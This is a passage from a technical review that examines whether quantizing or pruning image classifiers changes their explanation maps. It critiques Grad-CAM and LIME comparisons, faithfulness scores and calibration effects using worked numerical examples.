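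EigenCAM may also have exaggerated the differences. A principal component has no natural sign, so the method can turn a map into its negative unless the software prevents this. A map with evenly spread values and its negative would have an RMSE of about 147, and the most different 5% of pairs averaged between 144 and 167. Many of these pairs may be near reversals, which can occur without any change in what the network relied on. EigenCAM also does not use the class score, so it shows what dominates the layer's activations whether or not that pattern supports the label.

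A year later, Kerkouri, Tliba and colleagues (2024), in *Quantization Effects on Neural Networks Perception*, tested six networks on 10,000 ImageNet images with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM. They rounded both weights and activations. They and Rabbi and colleagues both describe this as a study of QAT, but Kerkouri and colleagues also write that they used PyTorch's QAT module "only for inference". They needed the module because PyTorch's other quantization tools do not provide slopes. If they did no retraining, the experiment simulated PTQ. The table sets Kerkouri and colleagues' correlations beside Rabbi and colleagues' Grad-CAM results for the nearest equivalent network.

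| Kerkouri and colleagues' network | 16-bit integers | INT8 | Rabbi and colleagues, INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet-1.0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | – |
| VGG16 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.982 (VGG19) |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.811 |
| ResNet50 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.878 (ResNet18) |
| DenseNet121 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.977 (DenseNet161) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.670 |

EfficientNet-B0 comes last in both experiments, even though they used different images, numbers of classes and rounding methods, so its sensitivity is the best-supported result about any single network. Neither explanation offered for it is convincing. Kerkouri and colleagues attribute it to a simple design with few parameters and no skip connections, but EfficientNet-B0 does have skip connections. Rabbi and colleagues attribute it to compound scaling, a rule for enlarging a network's depth, width and input size together, but EfficientNet-B0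 is the base network that compound scaling enlarges to produce the rest of its family.

DenseNet161 had one of the two highest correlations in Rabbi and colleagues' experiment, but DenseNet121's correlation of 0.56 is the second lowest of the six in Kerkouri and colleagues' experiment. The networks differ in size, and Kerkouri and colleagues also rounded activations, used a different explainer and classified images into 1,000 classes instead of two. Any of these differences could be responsible, so it is not safe to recommend DenseNets in general for preserving explanations.

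The 16-bit results serve as a check on the others, because a 16-bit integer has 65,536 possible values and rounding to them should hardly affect a network. Yet EfficientNet-B0's correlation was only 0.75 at 16 bits, and VGG16's was 0.88 at both precisions. Something else in the procedure must have altered the maps, such as the way the software replaced the slopes of the rounding steps. This could account for the whole change in VGG16 at INT8, but the correlations for ResNet50, DenseNet121 and EfficientNet-B0 fell by a further 0.3 or so between 16 and 8 bits.

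Both research groups also checked whether the maps still highlighted the right object, and found little change. Rogers and colleagues drew a box around the brightest region of each map and measured its overlap with the labelled object. The overlap for ResNet18 was 27.84% before quantization and 27.94% after, and the other three networks changed just as little. Kerkouri and colleagues used a separate network to outline the main object in each image. EfficientNet-B0's maps correlated with these outlines at 0.37 at full precision and 0.30 at INT8, and DenseNet121's at 0.31 and 0.29. Checking whether a map falls on the object is a poor way to detect change, because the map can move from one part of the object to another and score the same.

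### Medical images and vision transformers

Rabbi and colleagues left out transformers, which divide an image into patches and let each patch's representation draw on the others. In *qZACH-ViT*, Angelakis (2026) built a small transformer for medical images that produces its own attribution map. It scores each class at each of 196 patches and averages those scores to get the class's logit, so the scores are an exact breakdown of the logit by patch. Angelakis trained 210 copies on seven sets of images, including blood cells, chest X-rays and retinal scans, and converted them to INT8. Only 240 of 964,920 predicted labels changed. Across 3,600 pairs of original and INT8 maps, the rank correlation averaged 0.9944, and the maps shared 97% of their top 10% of patches.

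These figures are limited evidence that quantization preserves explanations. Angelakis used QAT, which simulates rounding during training, and compared each INT8 network with the network that came out of that training. The close match shows that the integer software reproduced the simulation faithfully, but not how rounding would change a network trained without it. The study's full-precision network can't provide that comparison because it does not compute scores for each patch.

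Angelakis also replaced the trained weights with random ones, which gives a rare baseline for similarity scores. The network's own maps from before and after the replacement had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but their rank correlation was −0.163 and they shared 10.9% of their top patches, close to the 10% expected by chance. Grad-CAM maps of the same network had a cosine similarity of 0.919 and shared 18.9% of their top patches. A cosine similarity of 0.96 in a quantization study is therefore not enough to show that the maps agree on which patches matter most.

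Fully quantized networks often become too inaccurate on mammograms to be acceptable, whatever their explanations look like. *Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* reports that INT8 weights and activations reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 73.0% to 66.5% and reduced the accuracy of ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, from 71.7% to 65.3%. Wide ResNet-50 lost only one point of accuracy, from 69.5% to 68.5%. But its F1 score, which combines how many cases of a class a model finds with how often it is right when it names that class, fell from 65.1 to 51.5. This drop reflects a marked change in which cases the network called malignant, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

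The study does not compare attribution maps, but its results show why such a comparison needs to separate out the predictions whose labels flipped. On the predictions where ViT-B/16's probabilities changed most, the original model was right 74.5% of the time and the INT8 version 25.5%. These figures add up to 100%, as they would in a two-class task if every one of those labels had flipped.

Pruning can also change explanations in medical imaging. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) found that the more weights pruning removed, the less the explanation maps resembled the original network's, though with some pruning methods the maps stayed relatively faithful to the pruned network.

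### Network traffic

Classifiers of tables and sensor readings often run on small devices too. Iftikhar, Rafiq and Hassan (*ExLightNet*, 2026) trained a compact convolutional network to recognise attacks on household devices from 40 measurements of each connection, such as packet rates and payload sizes. Rounding only its weights to INT8 shrank it from 162 to 37 kilobytes and lowered its macro-F1, the average F1 score across classes, by at most 0.007.

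Iftikhar and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates each measurement's Shapley credit, to show operators why the network raised an alarm. Payload sizes, header sizes and packet rates received the most credit. The researchers argue that the explanations apply to the deployed network because rounding only the weights leaves its sequence of operations unchanged. But keeping the same operations does not guarantee the same explanations. Rabbi and colleagues also rounded only the weights, and EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps became almost unrelated to the originals.

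## Do changed heatmaps show that the reasons changed?

Changed heatmaps are not enough on their own. Two maps can differ because the network changed, because the explainer is unreliable or because the maps explain different predictions. Even two accurate maps for the same label can differ if the image contains more than one good clue. To get from "the maps differ" to "the reasons differ", a researcher has to establish four things:

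| What has to be true | How it can fail | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The maps differ by more than the explainer's own variation | LIME draws different random masks | Explain the same model twice |
| Each map shows what drives its own model | The explainer ranks the wrong pixels highest | Deletion and insertion, compared with a random order |
| Both maps explain the same prediction | The label flips or the confidence drops | Use inputs with matching labels and confidence |
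| The two models depend on different parts of the image | Several parts are each enough for the label | Test each model on the other's map |

Rabbi and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests, but without a random order, and they report none of the other comparisons.

### Steady faithfulness scores

They summarise the two tests by subtracting the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. A larger difference means a more faithful heatmap.

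| Network | Grad-CAM, full precision | Grad-CAM, INT8 | Grad-CAM, INT4 | LIME, full precision | LIME, INT8 | LIME, INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.110 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| VGG19 | 0.341 | 0.341 | 0.337 | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.336 |
| ResNet18 | 0.263 | 0.266 | 0.254 | 0.127 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.312 | 0.332 | 0.293 | 0.056 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.243 | 0.309 | 0.291 | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.141 |

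Rabbi and colleagues describe the gap as almost unchanged and infer that quantization "does not noticeably change the features responsible for the original predictions". Yet they conclude that quantization "can substantially alter how the model actually arrives at its decisions". These statements can't both be right if they refer to the parts of the image that the network relies on.

The gap can't show whether the reasons changed, because each score appears to come from testing a network with its own map. Two maps can both be faithful when the models differ, as with the three-weight classifier. A steady gap shows only that the explainer works about as well on the quantized network as on the original. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes a related problem inside a single network. It optimizes maps directly for insertion and finds that the score can stay high even after the internal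 features behind the prediction have changed.

The gaps also change more than Rabbi and colleagues suggest. With Grad-CAM, the gap barely changes for DenseNet161, VGG19 and ResNet18, but it rises by a quarter for EfficientNet-B0 at INT8. With LIME, the gap falls by a fifth for VGG19 at INT4 and nearly triples for MobileNetV2 at INT8.

It is hard to know how large a gap should count as good. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) compares both curves with those from a random ordering of the pixels. If deletion and insertion used the same replacement for missing pixels, a random ordering would have an average gap of zero, since removing a random 30% of an image leaves the same kind of picture as adding back a random 70%. But Rabbi and colleagues used black for deletion and a blurred image for insertion. A network that classifies partly blurred images better than partly blacked-out ones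 could show a positive gap even for a random map. MobileNetV2's LIME gap of 0.056 might therefore be no better than chance.

A network may not treat a black or blurred image as empty either. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that an ImageNet classifier confidently predicted a class for most of the "empty" images they tried. If a two-class network classified a black image as steak, deleting pixels would hardly lower its confidence on steak photographs, however good the heatmap was. Quantization might also change how the network responds to black squares, which would change the deletion score even if the network treated real photographs as before.

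Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 explainers on ResNet50 and found that the ranking by deletion score depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. They prove that this happens even in a linear model, where setting features to zero favours integrated gradients and adding random noise favours plain gradients. The ranking by insertion score was steadier, but about 80% of that score came from images unlike anything in the training data. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that a deliberately wrong map called Fake-CAM can outscore leading explainers on existing faithfulness measures.

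### Two wheels, one label

Even a perfect explainer could produce different maps for two networks that use the same evidence. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) defines a minimal sufficient explanation as a smallest set of image patches that keeps at least 90% of the classifier's confidence when the rest of the image is blank or blurred. This guarantee is weaker than that of the sufficient reasons described earlier, but these explanations are practical to compute for large networks.

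Many photographs have several such sets. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, searched 5,000 ImageNet images, each divided into 49 patches. They found nearly seven sets per image for both VGG19 and ResNet50, with each set containing about seven patches. Many of these sets overlap, but *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that about 30% of images had more than one set even when the sets could share at most one patch. About 80% of images had a sufficient set that covered no more than 20% of the pixels, the same share of each map that Rabbi and colleagues compare in their overlap measure. Two maps could therefore each highlight enough evidence for the label and have almost no top pixels in common.

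Suppose a network recognises a bicycle by either wheel, and its margin over the only rival class equals the stronger of the two wheels' signals. The front wheel gives 2.00 and the rear wheel 1.98, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigns all the credit to the front wheel. Rounding might change the signals to 1.98 and 2.00, or it might destroy the network's ability to recognise the front wheel, leaving 0 and 2.00. In both cases, all the credit moves to the rear wheel.

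| | Original | Copy that still uses both wheels | Copy that lost the front wheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for front and rear | 100% and 0% | 0% and 100% | 0% and 100% |
| Confidence, whole photograph | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Confidence, front wheel only | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Confidence, rear wheel only | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Insertion minus deletion | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The two copies have identical heatmaps, both the opposite of the original's, so comparing heatmaps can't distinguish them. But the first copy still accepts either wheel, which means its sufficient evidence hasn't changed, while the second would fail on a photograph with the rear wheel hidden.

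The gap is misleading here too. It rises in the copy that lost a clue because hiding the rear wheel now removes all the evidence. The increases for MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 at INT8 could have a similar cause, or the quantized models could be responding differently to black squares.

LIME hides random combinations of patches, so it would split the credit almost equally between the two wheels for the original and for the copy that still uses both. A simple swap between equally good clues therefore explains changes in slope-based maps better than changes in LIME maps. It is unlikely to explain the results for the compact networks, whose LIME maps changed far more than their Grad-CAM maps.

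### When the explainer is weak

LIME did not work equally well on all five networks. MobileNetV2's gap at full precision averaged 0.056, with a standard deviation of 0.127 across images. If the gaps were roughly normally distributed, about a third of the images would have negative gaps, meaning that their average confidence was higher during deletion than during insertion. The low correlation between the original and INT8 maps, 0.384, may therefore partly come from comparing one poor explanation with another. But the maps can't be pure noise, because the correlations had a standard deviation of only 0.104, so nearly all of them must have been positive.

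DenseNet161 complicates this account. Its LIME gap was also small, at 0.110, yet its maps correlated at 0.987 after quantization. LIME was worse than Grad-CAM at finding the pixels that mattered for this network's predictions. Deleting pixels in LIME's order gave an area of 0.830, compared with 0.596 in Grad-CAM's order. The photographs may also have contained many clues that were each sufficient, so that hiding one made little difference, but that would not fully explain the small gap.

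LIME uses only a network's outputs, so if two networks respond almost identically to the same greyed-out photographs, LIME will give them almost identical maps, even if those maps pick out the wrong pixels. DenseNet161's result is therefore good evidence that rounding hardly changed its responses to such photographs. But LIME maps may disagree because the networks respond differently or because LIME used different masks.

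EfficientNet-B0's maps correlated at only 0.228, and this is harder to attribute to a failure of LIME because the network's gaps, 0.156 at full precision and 0.179 at INT8, were both larger than DenseNet161's. Comparing them with the gaps from a random ordering would show how much of them reflects real information about the network.

### Maps for opposite classes

Rabbi and colleagues also examined separately the images that the original network classified correctly but the quantized one did not. At INT8, average Grad-CAM correlations across networks ranged from −0.626 to −0.051 on the food photographs and from −0.358 to −0.108 on the vehicles. The ranges at INT4 were similar, and the overlap between the top 20% of pixels was generally below 0.12. The researchers conclude that these errors usually happen because the quantized network relies on different parts of the image.

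That conclusion depends on which class each map explains, which Rabbi and colleagues do not specify. Grad-CAM software commonly explains the predicted class unless the user selects another. With that setting, if only the quantized network misclassified a pizza as steak, its map would explain "steak" while the original network's map would explain "pizza".

In a two-class network, maps for opposite classes tend to be complementary by construction. With the usual training loss, each step changes the final layer's weights for the two classes by equal and opposite amounts, so the two sets of weights mirror each other except for their random starting values. *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes* (2024) adapts Grad-CAM to networks with a single output by reversing the sign of that output when the prediction is negative, which makes the mirroring exact.

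The tiny network used earlier to explain Grad-CAM had a weight of 0.5 for its wheel map and −0.25 for its road map. For the opposite class, the weights would be −0.5 and 0.25. After Grad-CAM turns negative values into zero, the two heatmaps are:

| Cell | Map for "bicycle" | Map for the other class |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0.5 | 0 |

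The two heatmaps have a correlation of −0.44 and share no highlighted cells, although both come from the same network, with the same weights and the same image.

Labels flip most often on low-margin images. If a photograph scores 1.05 for pizza and 1.00 for steak, a small rounding error could lower the pizza score to 0.99. The label would flip and the software would switch from the pizza map to the steak map, even though the network is still using almost the same evidence.

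*CASE* (2025) found that in networks with many classes, heatmaps for different classes often do not differ significantly. The result depended on the architecture and even on the layer. In DenseNet-201, maps from the last convolutional layer differed clearly between classes, but for most heatmap methods, maps from the normalization layer after it did not.

If Rabbi and colleagues explained the same class with both networks, their negative correlations would be strong evidence of a shift. A simple check would be to make heatmaps for both classes from each network, then compare pizza with pizza and steak with steak. They also don't report how many images were misclassified, and since accuracy fell only marginally, some of the averages may be based on very few images.

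### Repeated runs and matching inputs

For images whose label stayed the same, the most basic check is to run the explainer on one network several times. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) describes a way to do this for LIME. The image, network and superpixels stay fixed, each run uses new random masks, and the rank correlation is averaged over all pairs of runs.

*Inpainting Insights* (2026) gives an idea of what to expect. LIME explained each of 100 images ten times, and Kendall's $W$, which measures how well several rankings agree, averaged 0.889 for the ten most important superpixels. With $m$ runs, $W$ converts to an average rank correlation between pairs:

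$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW - 1}{m - 1} = \frac{10 \times 0.889 - 1}{9} \approx 0.88$$

The figure would differ for other networks and settings. *SAM* (2020) found that LIME's image maps often changed with the random seed and the number of masked images. If the same figure did apply here, sampling noise could explain most of the change in ResNet18's INT8 heatmaps (correlation 0.825), but not in EfficientNet-B0's (0.228).

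Repeated runs also allow a correction for noise. If the noise in the two maps is independent, we can estimate how similar they would be without it by dividing their correlation by the square root of the product of the two networks' repeat correlations. With repeat correlations of 0.88 for both versions, ResNet18's similarity would rise from 0.825 to 0.94, and EfficientNet-B0's from 0.228 to only 0.26. Even if EfficientNet-B0's repeat correlations were just 0.5, its corrected similarity would be 0.46. Grad-CAM gives the same map every time because it uses no random sampling, so a better control for it would be a nearly harmless change, such as conversion to 16 bits.

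The averages for all images also need recalculating without the flips. Suppose one image in ten changed label and the maps for these images correlated at −0.4. Dropping them would raise EfficientNet-B0's Grad-CAM similarity at INT8 from 0.670 to 0.79. If the same were true of its LIME maps, their similarity would rise only from 0.228 to 0.30, so flips wouldn't explain most of that change. A drop in confidence might also contribute. Comparing only images whose confidence barely changed would rule this out.

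### Testing each network on the other's map

Jiang and colleagues developed a way to check whether two networks use the same evidence, which they call cross-testing. They make a map with one network, reveal the image in that order to a second network, and record the second network's insertion score. Because networks differ in their usual confidence, they rescale each score $s$:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{s - b}{t - b}$$

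Here $t$ is the second network's average confidence on the original images and $b$ its average confidence on fully blurred ones.

This test distinguishes the two copies in the bicycle example. The original's map reveals the front wheel first. The copy that still uses both wheels becomes confident immediately and gets a rescaled score of 0.75, the same as with its own map. The copy that no longer uses the front wheel becomes confident only when the rear wheel appears, so it gets 0.25.

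The test should also run in the other direction, because the results may differ. That copy's own map, which reveals the rear wheel first, still scores 0.75 on the original. Jiang and colleagues found a similar asymmetry between architectures. Maps from older convolutional networks scored well on every type of network, but maps from ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, scored much lower on the older networks. They inferred that the older networks use fewer features, probably a subset of those the newer ones use. If a quantized network's maps scored well on the original but the original's maps scored poorly on the quantized network, that would suggest that rounding had removed some clues.

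Rabbi and colleagues already have the maps and networks for this test. Like insertion, it would rely on unnatural images, so it would still need a random ordering for comparison. But it would measure whether the regions that raise one network's confidence also raise the other's, which the existing scores can't show.

### Retrained copies

Even a real change from rounding may be no larger than the change from training the network again. Retraining produces another member of the Rashomon set, so the change it causes is a natural scale for judging the change from rounding. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, measured how much heatmaps vary with retraining. They took six pretrained image networks and added to each a small network, called a head, that predicts how authentic people find AI-generated images. They trained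 ten heads per network, with different random seeds and different splits of 1,367 images.

The table compares the average correlation between maps from these retrained versions with Rabbi and colleagues' results for INT8.

| Network | Retrained, Grad-CAM | INT8, Grad-CAM | Retrained, LIME | INT8, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.78 | 0.977 | 0.85 | 0.987 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.982 | 0.83 | 0.963 |
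| EfficientNet (B3 retrained, B0 quantized) | 0.85 | 0.670 | 0.76 | 0.228 |

Rounding DenseNet161 to INT8 changed its maps less than retraining its head did. For EfficientNet, rounding changed the maps more than retraining did, though the two results come from different members of the family. Re Depaolini and Hasson found that maps from different architectures agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted people's ratings about equally well. EfficientNet-B0's LIME correlation of 0.228 is closer to that weak agreement than to the agreement between retrained copies.

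Re Depaolini and Hasson's results are only a rough yardstick for Rabbi and colleagues' experiment. Re Depaolini and Hasson kept the pretrained networks frozen, so every version of a network computed the same image features and only the head differed. Retraining the whole network would probably change the maps more. Their networks also predicted a rating instead of a class, and before running Grad-CAM they removed feature maps that did not help prediction on the images they were explaining. LIME's linear model fitted the networks only moderately well, accounting for about 43% to 60% of the variation in their outputs. The right control for Rabbi and colleagues' experiment would be several copies of each network fine-tuned on the same photographs, with and without quantization.

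Re Depaolini and Hasson also show how to find differences in networks' reasons without heatmaps. People's ratings of authenticity correlated with their ratings of image quality at 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity by tracking quality. VGG19's predictions correlated with the authenticity ratings at 0.56 and EfficientNet-B3's at 0.50. After the researchers statistically controlled for quality, VGG19's correlation fell to 0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero, and EfficientNet-B3's fell to 0.20. VGG19 had predicted authenticity slightly better, but almost entirely by tracking quality. The same analysis could test whether a quantized classifier depends more on a particular shortcut than the original did, if someone knows which shortcut to look for.

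### Faithful maps of pruned networks

Pruning studies give further evidence that faithfulness can hold up while other properties of a network change. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* tested four ways of removing up to 95% of the weights from networks that classify chest X-rays and skin lesions. It masks the most important regions of each Grad-CAM map step by step and averages the relative fall in the predicted probability, a measure called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

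$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_0 - p_t}{p_0}$$

Here $p_0$ is the probability before masking, $p_t$ is the probability after step $t$, and $T$ is 20. With SNIP and GraSP, which use slopes to choose which weights to remove, this score stayed fairly steady even as predictive performance declined and the maps grew less like the original network's. Dividing by $p_0$ helps explain this, because a network whose probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4 under masking gets the same score as one whose probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1, although the second may have become much worse at its task.

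With the other two methods, faithfulness and performance fell together. Removing the smallest weights preserved both until most of the weights were gone, when both collapsed, and removing weights at random destroyed both almost immediately. But only the networks pruned with SNIP and GraSP were trained further after pruning, so the choice of weights may not be the only reason for the difference between the methods.

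The collapse also exposes a weakness in Grad-CAM. After the smallest 95% of weights were removed, at least 99% of the gradients that Grad-CAM uses were close to zero, but many of the activations were not. On chest X-rays, only 3.4% of ResNet-50's activations were near zero, compared with 58.4% before pruning. The network still responded to the image, though its predictions had become poor, but Grad-CAM had almost no gradients left to weight those responses. A blank or scattered heatmap can therefore mean that the gradients are too small for Grad-CAM to work.

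Suwal, Clifford and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?*, pruned a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into ten classes. Accuracy was 84.15% before pruning and 83.99% after 70% of the weights were removed. Integrated gradients was most faithful at the heaviest pruning levels, 50% to 70%, but the network's features became less coherent. The researchers extracted the visual patterns that mattered most for the label "parachute". In the original network, these were mostly brightly coloured canopies against a clear sky. At 70% pruning, the top pattern still included parachutes, but most of the others were mixed or irrelevant, such as abstract textures and text.

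This analysis of patterns was a visual inspection of one class. Suwal and colleagues also reset the remaining weights to their starting values and retrained them after each round of pruning, so the network could learn new features. Post-training quantization involves no such retraining, but a stable faithfulness score would be equally weak evidence that a quantized network had kept its original features.

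## Why can the reasons move when the answers do not?

Quantization does not change a label as long as the resulting error in the logits stays within the margin. An attribution map has no such threshold, so any change in the network's gradients, or in its responses to partly hidden images, changes the map at least a little.

That accounts for small changes, but not for EfficientNet-B0, whose LIME maps became almost unrelated to the originals. There are several candidate explanations, and the support for them varies:

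| Possible cause | Support |
|---|---|
| Calibration data leave some weight errors unpenalized | Derived, and measured for layer outputs but not for maps |
| Small output errors can come with large slope changes | Derived, and measured for noisy inputs and retrained networks |
| Errors in early layers do more damage than later ones | Measured at 4 bits, but the design favours this result |
| Channels in depthwise layers have very unequal ranges | Measured for accuracy, conjectured for maps |

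### What the calibration data leave free

GPFQ picks rounded weights that keep a layer's outputs on the calibration data close to the original outputs. Let each row of $X$ be one calibration input to a neuron, and let $e = w - q$ be the difference between its original and rounded weights. If we ignore errors from earlier layers, GPFQ tries to keep this quantity small:

$$\|Xw - Xq\|^2 = \|Xe\|^2 = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j \cdot e)^2$$

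The $v_j$ are perpendicular directions in the space of inputs. Each $\lambda_j$ is the sum of the squares of the calibration inputs' components along $v_j$. If no calibration input has a component along $v_j$, then $\lambda_j$ is zero, and a weight error in that direction, however large, adds nothing to the output error on the calibration inputs.

In the three-weight classifier, features 2 and 3 were always equal in the data, so no input had a component along (0, 1, −1). The INT4 error, (0, −0.4, 0.4), lies in that direction, so it doesn't change the score of any input in the data. But LIME hides features separately. When it hides feature 3, the input becomes (0, 1, 0), which scores 0.6 in the original model and 1.0 in the INT4 version.

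Matching the outputs can even distort the credit more than plain rounding does. In the earlier INT4 example, GPFQ came closer to the original sum than round-to-nearest did, but only by ignoring the third input.

Real layers may have many free directions. Zhang and colleagues show that GPFQ's error depends on the number of independent directions in which the inputs vary, not on the number of calibration examples. If a neuron has $N$ weights and its inputs span $l$ directions, their bound on the relative squared error is proportional to $l/N$, apart from a logarithmic factor and the size of the grid step. The neuron also has $N - l$ free directions, so when $l/N$ is smaller, the bound is tighter but the calibration data constrain the individual weights less. A 3 × 3 filter over 256 channels has 2,304 weights, so if its inputs spanned 300 directions, 2,004 would be free.

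*When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) proves that rounded weights can match the original layer's outputs better on calibration data but worse on other inputs. The proof constructs two sets of rounded weights for a layer with two inputs, both with arbitrarily small calibration error. The set with the smaller calibration error has the larger squared error on a new input, by exactly the square of the grid step.

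The effect can be large. *Coverage-Based Calibration for Post-Training Quantization via Weighted Set Cover over Outlier Channels* (2026) reports an experiment with the language model LLaMA-3-8B at INT4. Three channels in layer 14 sometimes take extreme values, but the random calibration samples did not activate them, and the layer's error was 4.44. Adding samples that did activate them cut the layer's error to 0.22. The total error over all layers fell from 7.24 to 2.95.

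Accuracy is often less sensitive to the calibration data. *Gradient-Based Post-Training Quantization* (2023) tested methods that tune the rounding by gradient descent and found that calibrating ImageNet classifiers on unusual natural images did not significantly reduce their accuracy. But accuracy on ordinary photographs doesn't measure how a network responds to a photograph with grey patches, which is not a natural image.

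Free directions may therefore have contributed to Rabbi and colleagues' results. They calibrated GPFQ and then used LIME, which runs the networks on partly hidden photographs. For the two compact networks, LIME's maps changed much more than Grad-CAM's, which need only the intact photograph. But DenseNet161's LIME maps hardly changed after the same procedure, so free directions alone can't be enough to cause such changes. Comparing the original and quantized networks' outputs on the partly hidden photographs would test this explanation directly, and LIME already computes those outputs.

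### Close outputs with distant slopes

Two functions can also be close on every possible input and still have very different slopes. Adding $\varepsilon \sin(x/\varepsilon^2)$ to a function changes its output by at most $\varepsilon$, but the slope of the added term is

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\varepsilon\sin\!\left(\frac{x}{\varepsilon^2}\right) = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\cos\!\left(\frac{x}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

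With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the output moves by at most 0.01 and the slope by up to 100.

Integrated gradients averages slopes along a path, which smooths out many ripples of this kind. The total credit also stays the same if quantization preserves the outputs at the image and the baseline, but its division among features can still change. For example, adding $\varepsilon \sin((x_1 - x_2)/\varepsilon^2)$ to a model with two features again changes no output by more than $\varepsilon$. The two features stay equal along the path from a baseline of (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), so the added term is zero there, but its slopes are $1/\varepsilon$ for feature 1 and $-1/\varepsilon$ for feature 2. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, feature 1 gains 100 units of credit and feature 2 loses 100.

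Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, prove more generally that for any two-class classifier, there is another that gives every input the same label but, except very near the boundary between the classes, has almost any slopes one chooses. They take an unrelated function with the desired slopes and add a constant in each region to give it the right sign. Adding a constant doesn't change the slopes.

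This proves only that such classifiers exist, but ordinary training produces a milder version of the problem. Black and colleagues trained networks on the same data with different random seeds, or with one training example removed. On a credit-risk dataset, networks with similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features.

Rounding doesn't add sine waves to a network, but it can make slopes jump. Many networks use ReLU, the function that turns negative values into zero. A ReLU neuron passes on slopes while its sum is positive and blocks them while it is negative, so a tiny change in the sum can switch it on or off. Consider a neuron that computes $\max(0,\ 4x_1 - 3.9x_2)$. INT4 rounding turns both weights into 4, apart from their signs. For the input (1, 1.02), this happens:

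| | Sum | Output | Slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.022 | 0.022 | 4 and −3.9 |
| INT4 | −0.08 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The output falls by only 0.022, but both features lose their entire influence through this neuron.

How often neurons switch in quantized classifiers is unknown, because neither Rabbi and colleagues nor Chung and colleagues counted the switches. Switching also can't be the main explanation for EfficientNet-B0, which replaces ReLU with swish, a smooth function whose slope changes gradually as a neuron's sum crosses zero.

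### Limits on how far a map can move

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, derive a limit on how far a slope-based map can move when the input changes. If $H$ is the network's greatest curvature, meaning how fast its slopes can change, and $L$ is the length of a path from input $x$ to input $x'$, then

$$\|\nabla g(x) - \nabla g(x')\| \le H L$$

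A ReLU network has no curvature between its kinks, the places where a neuron switches on or off. Dombrowski and colleagues show that when such a network's output stays constant along a path, the squared change in the map is at most the number of kinks on the path times the product of the layers' squared weight norms.

Quantization changes the weights and leaves the input alone, so these limits don't apply directly. The same argument does give a limit for weights if we replace the curvature with the rate at which the slopes change as the weights change. Write $g_w$ for the original network and $g_q$ for the rounded one. If $M$ is the largest value of that rate between the two sets of weights, then for a smooth network

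$$\|\nabla g_w(x) - \nabla g_q(x)\| \le M\,\|w - q\|$$

A small $H$ does not imply a small $M$. A linear classifier has no curvature, so its slopes are the same for every input. Those slopes are its weights, so rounding changes them by exactly the rounding error. In the three-weight example, the INT4 slopes differ by 0.4 on features 2 and 3 even though $H$ is zero. In a ReLU network, this change occurs in addition to the jumps in slope at the kinks.

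Training a network for low curvature may therefore protect its explanation maps less against rounding than against noisy inputs. When Dombrowski and colleagues added noise to images, a small classifier's output barely changed, but its gradient maps before and after had a correlation of only 0.32. The correlation was 0.73 in a network trained to be smoother. They did not test whether quantization also disturbs such a network's maps less.

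Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, do cover changes to the weights. They let every weight vary by a fixed percentage of its own size and carry the resulting ranges forwards and backwards through the network, which gives a range that must contain each slope. For small networks that classify skin conditions and chest X-rays, they could certify that no change of up to 2.5% in each weight would make the map highlight a chosen corner of the image. This worked only for networks trained to keep the ranges narrow, and that training lowered accuracy by 3% to 5%.

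Rounding often changes a weight by more than the certified 2.5%. At INT8, it can move a weight by up to 0.39% of the largest weight that shares its scale. For a weight less than about 16% as large as that one, that change can exceed 2.5% of its own size. At INT4, rounding can move a weight by up to 7.1% of the largest weight, so even large weights can leave the certified range. A map may still change very little, because the certificate covers the worst possible combination of changes, which rounding is unlikely to produce.

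### Damage from early layers

Chung and colleagues tried to find out which layers cause the damage. They converted VGG-16, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 to 4-bit integers layer by layer, starting at the input. As they went, they compared the partly quantized network's maps with the original's on 500 ImageNet images. They also measured the root mean squared difference between the two networks' activations.

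Errors from the early layers did the most harm to the maps, even though the activation error grew fastest in the deeper layers of ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 and in the middle layers of VGG-16. The researchers had expected the maps to change most where the error grew most.

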